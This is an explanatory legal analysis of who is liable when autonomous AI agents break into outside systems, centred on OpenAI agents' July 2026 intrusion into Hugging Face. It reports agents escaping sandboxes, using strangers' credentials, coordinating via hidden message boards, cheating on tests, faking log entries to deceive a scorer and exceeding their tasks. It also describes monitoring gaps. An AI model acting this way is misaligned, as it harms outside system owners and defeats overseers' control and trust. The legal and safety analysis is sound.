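# Legal responsibility for intrusions by autonomous AI agents, and what governments can require of frontier AI developers

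## AI agents, the people behind them and the kinds of legal responsibility

An AI agent is a computer system in which an AI model pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, program code or login credentials. An intrusion is access to a computer system without its owner's permission. Until 2026, lawyers could treat intrusions that an agent made without human orders as largely hypothetical. That year, the American AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, as The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) recounts. Legislatures wrote most hacking laws for people who meant to break in. Two bodies of law are now relevant. One determines who pays or faces punishment after an intrusion, and the other sets duties intended to make companies keep their agents under control beforehand.

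### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot responds to text with text, and a person carries out any action that follows. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that chatbots often cause harm through a user who acts on the output, for instance by running malicious code that the model wrote, whereas an agent can hack a website directly. A person gives the agent's model a goal and some tools, and the model then works in a loop, using the result of each step to choose the next, as Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* explains. The model therefore forms its plan as it works, and the person who set the task may never see that plan.

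Definitions vary with their purpose. A summary of a US Senate bill, the Office of Senator Warner's *AI AGENT Act* (2026), speaks of systems that make decisions "with minimal human oversight in service of a defined goal". An expert group whose work appears in the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* keeps "AI agent" for the single system and "agentic AI" for several agents that work together over long periods. Staufer and colleagues offer something closer to a test. They required four properties of every product in their survey:

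- It works with little oversight and makes consequential decisions without continuous input from the user.
- It can make at least three tool calls on its own towards a high-level goal.
- It has write access to a computer and can select its tools.
- It copes with under-specified instructions across a range of tasks.

These criteria were written to select 30 products for study, but a court could use logs and settings to establish whether a product meets each one.

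Staufer and colleagues rate autonomy on a five-level scale, from a user who directs every decision to one who only observes. At the end of 2025, web-browsing agents sat at the top two levels, and two of the five surveyed gave users no way to intervene before the agent finished. Some products asked for approval only before risky steps such as a payment or a login. A single product can also both answer questions and act on websites, so users may not foresee which requests will lead to real actions. The level of autonomy matters a good deal for responsibility, because a user who approves each step has chosen the agent's actions, while one who types a single sentence and leaves has chosen only the goal.

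Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, told Live Science that an agent's autonomy always starts from a task, credentials, tools or access that a human supplies. An investigator can trace that input, but the fact that someone supplied it does not prove criminal intent. Intent in a criminal statute is a state of a person's mind, and Staufer and colleagues note that verbs such as "pursue" and "choose", when applied to agents, are shorthand for computation and do not imply human-like intention.

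### The chain of parties

Several parties are usually involved in building, selling and using an AI agent. The American law firm Dickinson Wright, in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), lists the developer that trained the model, the vendor that packaged it as an agent product, the business that turned it on and gave it credentials (the deployer), and the employee who put it to work, sometimes without the knowledge of the business's lawyers. Outside a business, the person who puts the agent to work is the user.

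Willing (2026), in *Claude-Powered Cursor AI Agent Deletes an Entire Company Database in 9 Seconds*, reports that in April 2026 a coding agent wiped the database and backups of PocketOS, a firm that supplies software to the car trade. Anthropic had developed the model, Cursor had built the agent, and PocketOS had deployed it. The accident damaged the deployer's own data, so it was not an intrusion. An intrusion adds another party, the owner of the system broken into, who typically has no contract with the developer, the agent builder or the deployer and never agreed to bear any of the risk.

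Control is spread along the chain. In one product that Staufer and colleagues examined, HubSpot's agent builder for businesses, the vendor cannot anticipate every use customers will make of an agent, and the customers cannot inspect the underlying model. Each can say with some truth that the other had the missing information. There are fewer developers than vendors, since almost all of the 30 products ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models.

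During internal use, meaning training, testing or running a model inside the developer's own company, the developer fills most of the roles in this chain. It trains the model, builds the software around it, sets the task and grants the access, so it is also vendor, deployer and user. Outside testers can add another party. According to The Indian Express, Meta attributed its own incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for it, which mistakenly gave a model internet access. Little is publicly known about internal agents. Staufer and colleagues left company-internal systems out of their survey, so its findings on approval steps and stop buttons cannot be assumed to apply to them.

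### Why the agent itself cannot answer

An AI agent has no legal personality, so it cannot own property, owe a debt or stand trial. As the law firm Dickinson Wright put it, "You can't sue it, fine it, or put it in jail." *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares AI systems with dogs, which can injure people but are still objects in law, so any responsibility must fall on a person or a company.

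In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on another's behalf, and both sides must consent to the arrangement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a language model cannot consent, but expects courts to treat the system as the deployer's instrument and hold the deployer responsible for what it does. Dickinson Wright cites the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, for the same view of computer programs. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). It rejected the airline's argument that its website chatbot was responsible for its own statements, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes, and held the airline to what the chatbot had told a customer.

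This reasoning rules out "the AI did it" as a complete defence. But Air Canada had put its chatbot on its own website to speak to its own customers, whereas an intrusion is an act against a stranger that perhaps nobody in the company wanted. Calling the agent a tool establishes whose tool it was but leaves open whether the owner was at fault.

In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil observes that if an OpenAI employee had broken into another company's servers, OpenAI would be liable for that employee's wrong. This is vicarious liability, in which one party is liable for a wrong that another committed. It does not cover a break-in by an AI agent, because software cannot commit a legal wrong. Scholars call this a "responsibility gap", though a company can still be liable for its own conduct.

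### Criminal, civil and regulatory cases

Three kinds of proceeding can reach that conduct, and a company may face all of them over one incident.

| | Who brings the case | What they must prove | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | A public prosecutor | A forbidden act and usually a mental element, beyond reasonable doubt | Prison, fines, repayment to victims |
| Civil liability | Usually the party that suffered harm | A legal wrong and the resulting loss, as more likely than not | Compensation, or a court order to stop |
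| Regulation | A government agency | Breach of a duty in a statute or rule, often without proof of loss | Orders to change practices, penalties |

A human hacker can be sentenced to years in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Soldier Sentenced for Hacking and Extortion Scheme* (2026) reports that a 22-year-old who had conspired to hack and extort telecommunications companies was sentenced to 70 months in prison and ordered to pay $294,978 in restitution. An AI agent cannot be punished in these ways, and a company can be fined but not imprisoned. Tucker's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) reports that some legal experts expect any criminal investigation of the 2026 incidents to face an extremely high burden, because the intrusions were autonomous and no evidence has emerged that anyone designed the models to hack other networks.

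Civil claims have a lower burden of proof, and more people and companies can bring them. The Indian Express lists as possible claimants the companies whose defences failed, their workers, customers whose data a breach exposed, and shareholders who lost money because of it. But a civil claim depends on somebody choosing to sue, while a prosecutor or regulator can act even if the victim doesn't. The head of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July 2026, said he had no plans to sue.

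Regulators look at how a company behaved. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that Aaron Rieke, a former official of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, said at a congressional panel, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company."

### Five standards of fault

Suppose a company asks its AI agent to collect figures on public health spending. A government website blocks the agent, which then finds a weakness in the site and breaks in. The versions below keep the intrusion the same and change only the company's part, to show how bad its conduct has to be for it to be legally responsible.

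*Intent.* The manager wants the agent inside the site and sets the task for that purpose. She need not type the word "hack".

*Knowledge.* The manager wants only the figures, but she knows from the logs that the agent forced its way past every block it met in fifty earlier runs. She starts it again, practically certain that it will do the same.

In a case of *recklessness*, she has seen it happen twice and recognises a serious risk, but she leaves the agent connected to the open internet with no good reason to take that risk.

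*Negligence.* She never thinks of the risk, but a reasonable company in the same position would have, and it would have restricted the agent's access or had a person approve unusual steps. The claimant must show a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused.

Under *strict liability*, a company must pay damages if its AI agent breaks into a system, even if the company took every reasonable precaution.

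Intent, knowledge and recklessness are states of mind, and a prosecutor generally has to prove whichever one the offence requires. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) explains that the main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, uses all three in different provisions. They are easily confused. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told The Straits Times that a defendant would have to be "at least reckless", but then described someone substantially certain that the crime would occur, which is closer to the usual meaning of knowledge. If recklessness is enough, a prosecutor has considerably less to prove, because awareness of a serious and unjustified risk will do.

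Negligence depends on what the defendant ought to have foreseen. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) doubts that it fits users well, since an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt and the user can foresee only some of them. The same paper expects this difficulty to shrink as the dangers become common knowledge. *Law at the Speed of AI* goes further and argues that, because of published incidents, unauthorised acts by agents are already among the things a deployer knows or ought to know about. Calo thinks OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent if somebody sued it, but that later defendants could not. Both positions can be true, because a frontier developer, meaning a developer of the most capable models, will struggle after July 2026 to claim that it could not have foreseen such acts, while a member of the public who asks an assistant to book a table can make that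 claim much more credibly.

Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, gave Tucker the example of a tiger whose owner put no lock on the cage. He used it to illustrate negligence, which depends on what the owner knew and failed to do. But under the traditional common-law rule, a tiger's keeper is strictly liable for the injuries it causes, even if the cage was locked. Courts and legislatures have yet to decide whether to treat AI agents like tigers or like ordinary products that need reasonable care.

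### Three situations that public debate runs together

News reports use "AI hack" for events that have little in common legally.

In some cases a person orders the attack. BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* describes a young man who used commercially available agents to access the data of at least 14 companies. He intended the intrusions and used the agents as tools, so his own guilt raises no new legal question. The developer's liability is less clear. *Operational Agency* (2026), a scholarly proposal for weighing each party's contribution to a harm, accepts that a malicious prompt can be a superseding cause, meaning a later act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. But it says a developer who negligently built an easily exploited tool may still bear part of the blame.

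In other cases the agent oversteps during a lawful task. An Australian named Andrew asked OpenClaw, an agent program running Anthropic's Claude model, to book him into a gym class. According to Android Authority, the agent found a flaw that let it book classes months further ahead than the system was meant to allow. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he then asked whether the agent could move him up. It removed a stranger from the list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, said that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it.

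Small facts can affect who is responsible in such a case. Android Authority reports that Andrew asked *if* the agent could move him up, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked it to, which implicates him more. *Operational Agency* would put most of the responsibility for a truly naive user's agent on the developer, but Andrew works for an AI company and is unlikely to be that naive. It is also debatable whether the agent broke into anything, because the gym's software had no safeguard against one customer cancelling another's place. None of the parties wanted a stranger to lose a place, and each can point to a failing by one of the others.

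The remaining cases, which include the gravest intrusions of 2026, arise during a developer's own training or testing. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal evaluations, without the safeguards that the company puts on its public products. The health-spending example above also resembles a real case from June 2026, when an OpenAI model researching government spending on skin medicines got into an Australian government statistics service. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says this happened during internal training and evaluation, although early descriptions of an agent "researching public healthcare spending" could easily suggest that a customer had assigned the task. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the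 company as saying that it never intended to release the model.

That difference changes the legal argument. OpenAI chose the task, the safeguards and the network connection itself, so it cannot blame a customer's prompt or a deployer's careless settings. It also holds most of the evidence, so a victim who wants to show what the company's staff knew, and when, must rely largely on the company's own logs. A victim may not learn of the intrusion without being told. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not detected the intrusion themselves.

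## What happened in the 2026 intrusions, and who controlled what

The best-documented intrusion of 2026 is the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the record comes from OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack. OpenAI published a technical report with a timed chronology on 26 August 2026. The same day, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

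METR's independence had limits. It took no payment but used free computing credits worth roughly $400,000, and OpenAI chose the dates under review and could redact any non-public information. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or response, or check the claims in OpenAI's report. It delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. METR's findings are therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but the evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, comes largely from OpenAI itself. The Decoder reports that METR had called for deeper inquiries, for instance into whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, and accepts that these could take weeks or months.

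### The test and its rules

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, from a target program. The agent was told that it must use one specified flaw and that any other approach would fail. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face or any other real company.

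OpenAI runs such tests to learn the most a model can do before deciding what safeguards it needs, so it had switched off the filters that block hacking in its public products. Containment therefore depended on the sandbox, a closed environment without direct internet access. All the agents could install software through the same internal package store, JFrog's Artifactory.

METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Models had also earned rewards in training when they completed tasks by probing the systems around them. In a later review, OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

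The test was also faulty. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into by the specified route. OpenAI gives a lower figure of 198 tasks out of 898 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An agent built not to give up had a strong incentive to cheat when it could not complete its task.

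### Warning signs from May to July

The first signs came from ordinary training runs. On 8 May an agent could not reach files it needed for a spreadsheet task, so it tried to get onto the internet through Artifactory and failed. By 13 May agents were leaving one another notes in the store. That day an agent used a user's access token, which was already exposed online, to search Hugging Face for a missing file.

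On 26 May, agents reached the internet through Artifactory. Others, using a web connection OpenAI had provided, created a repository on Hugging Face with strangers' exposed tokens and set up a relay there. OpenAI says it has no evidence linking this episode to the July attack, but its agents had used other people's Hugging Face credentials more than six weeks before the break-in. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the notes and also saw some forbidden internet access.

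On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about scanning on the research network. Responders traced the scan to the run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required. That advice is the hardest entry in OpenAI's chronology to defend, although the activity they were looking at was still inside OpenAI's own systems.

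The agents continued until their traffic caused an Artifactory outage on 4 July. Responders then found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took it offline, rebuilt it, withdrew the shared login and blocked the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI reported the main flaw to JFrog on 6 July and restarted the tests on 7 July.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know of the message board or understand why it mattered at the time, although one team had seen it in May and responders had described it in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company blamed failed alignment (training models to act as intended) as much as failed security.

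### The attack, 8 to 13 July

Agents were back on the internet on 8 July, within about a day of the restart, and they soon exploited another previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. That evening one of them started a new message board. METR found that about 1,200 agents used it over the next five days, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

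On 9 July, before reaching Hugging Face, agents broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base for later steps. Modal says that its own platform was not compromised. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July the same agent extracted a Hugging Face server's secrets, and by the afternoon agents were running commands on the company's machines.

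About 700 agents took part. METR looked separately at 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. A large share of the agents stopped at the same time, about 01:30 on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July, a little over two days after the first break-in.

By then agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines. They had gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, collected credentials for several internal services and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also copied some private data, including a 731-megabyte file from a user's account. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical account, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". On the published evidence,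 the harm was lost confidentiality and the cost of investigating and rebuilding, rather than destroyed data.

OpenAI and METR disagree about the agents' purpose at Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents went looking for solutions to steal. METR found that they had worked out how to generate the flags within hours, and that many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. On METR's reading, their main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could disguise their cheating, because they expected it to read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could simply have submitted the flags.

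### What OpenAI was not monitoring

METR also found that agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined it anyway. Nobody at OpenAI read those notes at the time. The notes matter to OpenAI's responsibility because anyone reading them then would have seen what was happening.

OpenAI had software that scanned models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had focused it on staff's use of coding agents more than on research workloads such as these tests. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That claim warrants some caution because OpenAI improved its detection after studying this incident. But in making the claim, OpenAI concedes that such a precaution was technically possible, and a claimant would quote that concession.

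OpenAI similarly concedes that, in experiments after the incident, the instructions it gives to its public products and the accompanying software could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A test of maximum capability might reasonably leave them out, but the company then depends on its other protections working.

The logs may also be unreliable, because agents worked on ways to fake the record of their own actions to fool the scorer. METR found clear evidence of faked entries in 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined. All were small tests, but METR could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile fully, and anyone relying on these transcripts in court would have to ask how OpenAI verified them.

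### Who discovered the attack, and when

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, but had not identified the attacker. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about agents breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, rather than about the intrusion at Hugging Face. Responders began to stop the test runs at 17:37. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its own intruder. Willison (2026) highlights this moment in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* because it was how OpenAI found out that it was responsible. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and announced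 the incident publicly on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI therefore took about nine days to learn that its agents had broken in, and one more day to tell the public. Its disclosure of other incidents looks worse.

### RubyGems and the German wiki

RubyGems is a public library of software packages for the Ruby programming language. Agents uploaded more than 2,000 malicious packages to it on 11 and 12 May, and its maintainers closed new registrations for four days, according to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*. The packages made a linked documentation site fetch papers that anyone could have downloaded directly from British local government websites. Agents also tried to steal users' access keys through a flaw that became known only in July.

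On 11 September, researchers from a non-profit called the Nightingale Collective became the first to publicly connect the attack with OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* sets out some of their evidence: hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or author field, and the agents had opened 49 of the same files as agents that OpenAI had already acknowledged. OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own and said they had been carrying out "benign tasks", apparently in a training run. The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* reports that RubyGems found no evidence that the attempt to steal keys had succeeded, and could not determine whether AI agents had written the packages.

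OpenAI's word "benign" is a fair description of collecting council papers, but not of trying to steal other people's keys. One of the agents left a comment in its code calling the program a "malicious crawler". Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, sees two possible explanations for OpenAI's four months of silence. Either OpenAI could not find the attack in its own logs even after July, which would suggest poor monitoring, or it found the attack and chose not to tell RubyGems.

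There is some evidence of the second for the acknowledged agents, which had taken over a German-language wiki and used it as a message board for cheating on tests. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had revealed it, and that unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks.

### Anthropic, Meta, Google and the contractor Irregular

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models, one of them internal, had entered three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that went back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The tests were misconfigured. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September, according to The Standard.

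The contractor Irregular was running the test in Meta's incident, and Meta blames it for the misconfiguration. A Google model also broke into an outside system during one of Irregular's tests.

OpenAI alone had control in July, but a developer that uses a contractor shares it. Irregular decided what the model could reach, while the developer had trained the model and chosen who would test it. A wrong network setting explains how a model got out, but not fully why it then broke into something, because that also depends on training in which the contractor presumably had no part. The wording of the task may matter as well, since a model told that it is in a hacking exercise might treat every machine it can reach as a permitted target. Meta's explanation is therefore relevant to Irregular's fault but does not rule out fault by Meta.

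| Intrusion | Who ran the agents | Safeguards and setup | Known harm | Time until disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI, in a capability test | Filters off on purpose; some tasks impossible; flaws in the shared package store | Credentials, private code and some private data taken | 10 days from the break-in |
| RubyGems, May | OpenAI, apparently in a training run | OpenAI's statement gave no details | Registrations closed for four days; attempted theft of keys | 4 months, after outside researchers published |
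| German wiki, 2026 | OpenAI | Agents were cheating on tests | Agents took over the site as a message board | OpenAI confirmed it after a press report |
| Three organisations, from April | Anthropic, in cybersecurity tests | Faulty configuration | A malicious package ran on 15 systems | About 3 months from the earliest tests |
| Meta's incident, 2026 | Irregular, testing Meta's model | Internet access given by mistake, according to Meta | Access to an outside system | Date of the intrusion not established here |

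### How many incidents there have been

The latest count comes from a lawsuit by the California Attorney General. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is not a count of victims, because losing control can include an agent leaving its sandbox without touching anything that belongs to someone else. The figure also relies on the state's description of what OpenAI said, in a document written to win a case.

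The number of organisations OpenAI has notified is less clear. The state says it has received redacted copies of "a few dozen" messages from OpenAI to outsiders about selected incidents. One organisation may have received several of them, and the state complains that OpenAI has refused to give details of the rest.

California's other allegations go well beyond what OpenAI has admitted. OpenAI accepts that its agents broke in and that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. California alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, broke its own policies and put growth ahead of safety. METR's findings don't settle these allegations, because METR studied the agents and not the company's decisions. In its summary, California says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed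 it, but in OpenAI's chronology, its own alert came first and Hugging Face then provided the connection to the attack.

### Could OpenAI have foreseen it?

Whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how precisely it has to be described. Very few people would have predicted that 700 agents would organise themselves and break into Hugging Face over a weekend. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called it "an absolutely wild incident" on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. But OpenAI had much more specific warning of a simpler danger, that an agent whose task was blocked would escape its sandbox and use strangers' credentials, because its agents had done both by the end of May.

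OpenAI had good reason to expect agents to find another new flaw in Artifactory, because they had already found one in June. It could not have known which flaw would come next, and its best reply is that it acted on what it found. After the outage it rebuilt Artifactory and blocked the known weaknesses, and the agents then got out through a flaw that even the manufacturer had not discovered.

In its August report, OpenAI called the July attack the first known case of a group of AI agents "acting offensively without authorization". Sixteen days later, it confirmed that its agents had been behind the RubyGems attack in May. Perhaps OpenAI did not consider the May attack offensive, or perhaps it did not yet know that its agents were responsible. Not knowing would help OpenAI against a charge that it knew of the danger, but much less against a charge of negligence.

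### Who could have stopped the agents?

OpenAI owned the machines, launched the runs and could end them. On 27 June its staff decided not to, and on 7 July the company chose to restart. On 19 July its responders began ending the runs about five and a half hours after the alert.

OpenAI's control was slower and less complete than that suggests. It says it has been developing tools to find and halt test runs across the company only since the attack. It did not report until 23 July that all work with the research model's family had been shut down, and on 29 July it found one more version running. Because of these limits, stopping the agents might have taken hours or days, but the limits do not explain the decision in June to let them continue.

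Hugging Face revoked credentials and closed its own systems, but it could not switch off an agent running on OpenAI's computers or even tell whose agent it was. In the Meta and Google tests, Irregular was best placed to cut the connection. How quickly the developers could have done so themselves would depend on what access they had kept.

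## Computer crime law and the problem of intent

OpenAI's power to stop its agents does not by itself make the company guilty of hacking. Most offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030, require that someone meant to get in, and a prosecutor has to prove that intent however much harm the victim suffered.

### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires

The broadest offence, in subsection (a)(2), applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or beyond the access they have, and so obtains information. Most of this is easy to show for the July attack, but intent is harder. Hugging Face's servers were "protected computers", a term that covers practically every machine connected to the internet. The agents had no permission to access them, and they took credentials, private code and data.

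In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly", the word in the original 1984 text, with "intentionally". A Senate committee explained that the entry had to be the person's "conscious objective", so even knowledge may not be enough. The manager in the health-spending example arguably falls outside the offence if she was practically certain that her agent would break in but would have preferred that it didn't. However, a jury could infer from repeated runs that she was content with the break-ins.

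Subsection (a)(5) creates three offences for causing damage. The prison terms below are the usual maximums for a first offence. The two longer terms apply only if the offence causes a further harm, such as losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

| Offence | State of mind about the entry | State of mind about the damage | Maximum | If nobody ordered or knew of the intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
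| (a)(5)(A) | No entry needed, but the person must knowingly send a program or command | Intent | 10 years | Fails on damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intent | Recklessness | 5 years | Fails on entry |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intent | None, if damage and loss result | 1 year | Fails on entry |

The CFAA punishes recklessness only about damage, and only in someone who has already entered a system intentionally. A company that tests its agents recklessly but never means them to enter anyone's system therefore does not commit the middle offence. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes for a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents", but such recklessness is not enough for this offence.

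The first offence, (a)(5)(A), comes closest to fitting the RubyGems attack. It does not require unauthorised access, which a prosecutor might struggle to prove because RubyGems lets members of the public upload packages. But the prosecutor would need to show that a person intended the damage, and OpenAI has described the agents' tasks there as benign. At Hugging Face, it is also debatable whether the agents caused damage. The CFAA defines damage as impairment of the integrity or availability of data, programs or systems, and courts have disagreed about whether copying files alone qualifies. A prosecutor would probably rely on the 41 production machines on which the agents ran their own code.

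The nearest precedent is the case of Robert Morris, a graduate student who in 1988 released a self-copying program that spread across the early internet and crashed many of the computers it reached. He had not meant to crash them. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant the program to enter other people's computers without permission, and the statute as it then stood did not require proof that he intended the damage. So a program's unexpected behaviour is no defence for someone who intended the intrusion. Nobody has produced evidence that anyone at OpenAI had a comparable intention.

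Federal law also punishes anyone who "willfully causes" another to commit a crime, even if the intermediary is innocent, such as a child or an unwitting courier. A court could probably treat software as such an intermediary. That would help prosecute the young man who used agents to enter 14 companies, but when nobody wanted the break-in, the word "willfully" raises the same problem of missing intent.

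Victims can sue under subsection (g) if they have lost at least $5,000, as Dickinson Wright notes. The cost of investigating and repairing an intrusion counts towards that sum, so Hugging Face would almost certainly qualify. But the suit must be against a "violator", so the victim has to prove the same mental element as a prosecutor, though to the lower civil standard. The subsection also rules out claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software, which would bar a claim that OpenAI designed its agents carelessly. A victim might avoid the bar by arguing that OpenAI ran them carelessly, but would still have to prove an intentional entry. The bar covers only claims under the CFAA, so ordinary negligence suits under state law remain possible.

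### Borrowing a state of mind from employees

A company has no mind, so American courts attribute its employees' intent to it. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railway whose traffic managers had given sugar shippers illegal rebates on freight. Federal courts now hold a company responsible for a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if the company had forbidden the conduct. Hilton Hotels argued in 1972 that it was not liable because its purchasing agent had defied instructions, and lost.

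When an AI agent carries out an intrusion, there is no employee whose intent a court can attribute to the company. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that even if an agent "may intentionally be doing something", this will be hard to attribute to a company.

There is a respectable case for attributing an agent's intent to the company anyway. Otherwise, a company that replaces an employee with an agent sheds its criminal liability for the same act. The July agents also wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a similar note in an employee's files would help a prosecutor prove intent. The counterargument is that *New York Central* concerned human beings with mental states, while an AI agent that courts treat as the company's instrument has no intent to attribute. Just Security makes the related point that criminal law has traditionally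 looked to a technology's operator, and that generative AI blurs the line between a tool and an independent actor.

Even a court that accepted the analogy would have to decide whether the agents acted within their role and for OpenAI's benefit. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) suggests that an AI agent's authority depends on the permissions, credentials, instructions and system access that the company gave it. OpenAI gave the agents a package store and a set of test targets, but no access to Hugging Face's servers. According to METR's interpretation, the agents were mainly trying to hide their cheating from OpenAI's scorer. An employee who burgled a stranger's office to deceive his boss would not obviously be acting for the boss's benefit, but a prosecutor could respond that the agents were still trying to complete their assigned work.

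A second doctrine covers knowledge scattered across a company. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, and the bank failed to file the required reports. The appeals court let the jury add together what different employees knew. Applied to OpenAI, the doctrine would let a jury combine what one team saw in May with what incident responders saw in June, even if the company's leaders understood neither.

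Pooling employees' knowledge, as in *Bank of New England*, would let a prosecutor prove knowledge, but the CFAA requires intent. Combining what several innocent employees each knew does not show that any of them intended a break-in. In a 2010 civil fraud case, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected a similar attempt to combine fragments into a guilty state of mind. *Bank of New England* also concerned what employees knew, so it is doubtful that it covers notes that agents left in a log and no one read.

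### Continuing after a warning

The best evidence against OpenAI is the decision on 27 June to let the run continue and the decision on 7 July to restart testing. This evidence falls well short of proving that OpenAI knew the agents would break into another company. The responders had seen activity only inside OpenAI's own network, and they made repairs before the restart. American law treats deliberate blindness as knowledge, but only if a person believes that something is very probably true and takes active steps to avoid confirming it. OpenAI's failure to read the agents' reasoning looks more like neglect, because it had directed its monitoring at other work.

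Recklessness is much more plausible, if a prosecutor can identify someone who was actually aware of the risk. In May, agents used strangers' Hugging Face credentials, which makes the risk to outsiders fairly concrete. The repairs count against recklessness, since a person who tries to remove a danger has not ignored it. Whether the repairs were enough depends on facts that OpenAI has not published, such as who approved the restart and what that person had been told about May. A prosecutor who proved recklessness would still have to prove the intentional entry that (a)(5)(B) requires.

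A company that restarted similar tests today without better containment would be in a worse legal position. If its agents broke into outside systems run after run and it kept using the results, a jury might reasonably conclude that it wanted the break-ins to happen.

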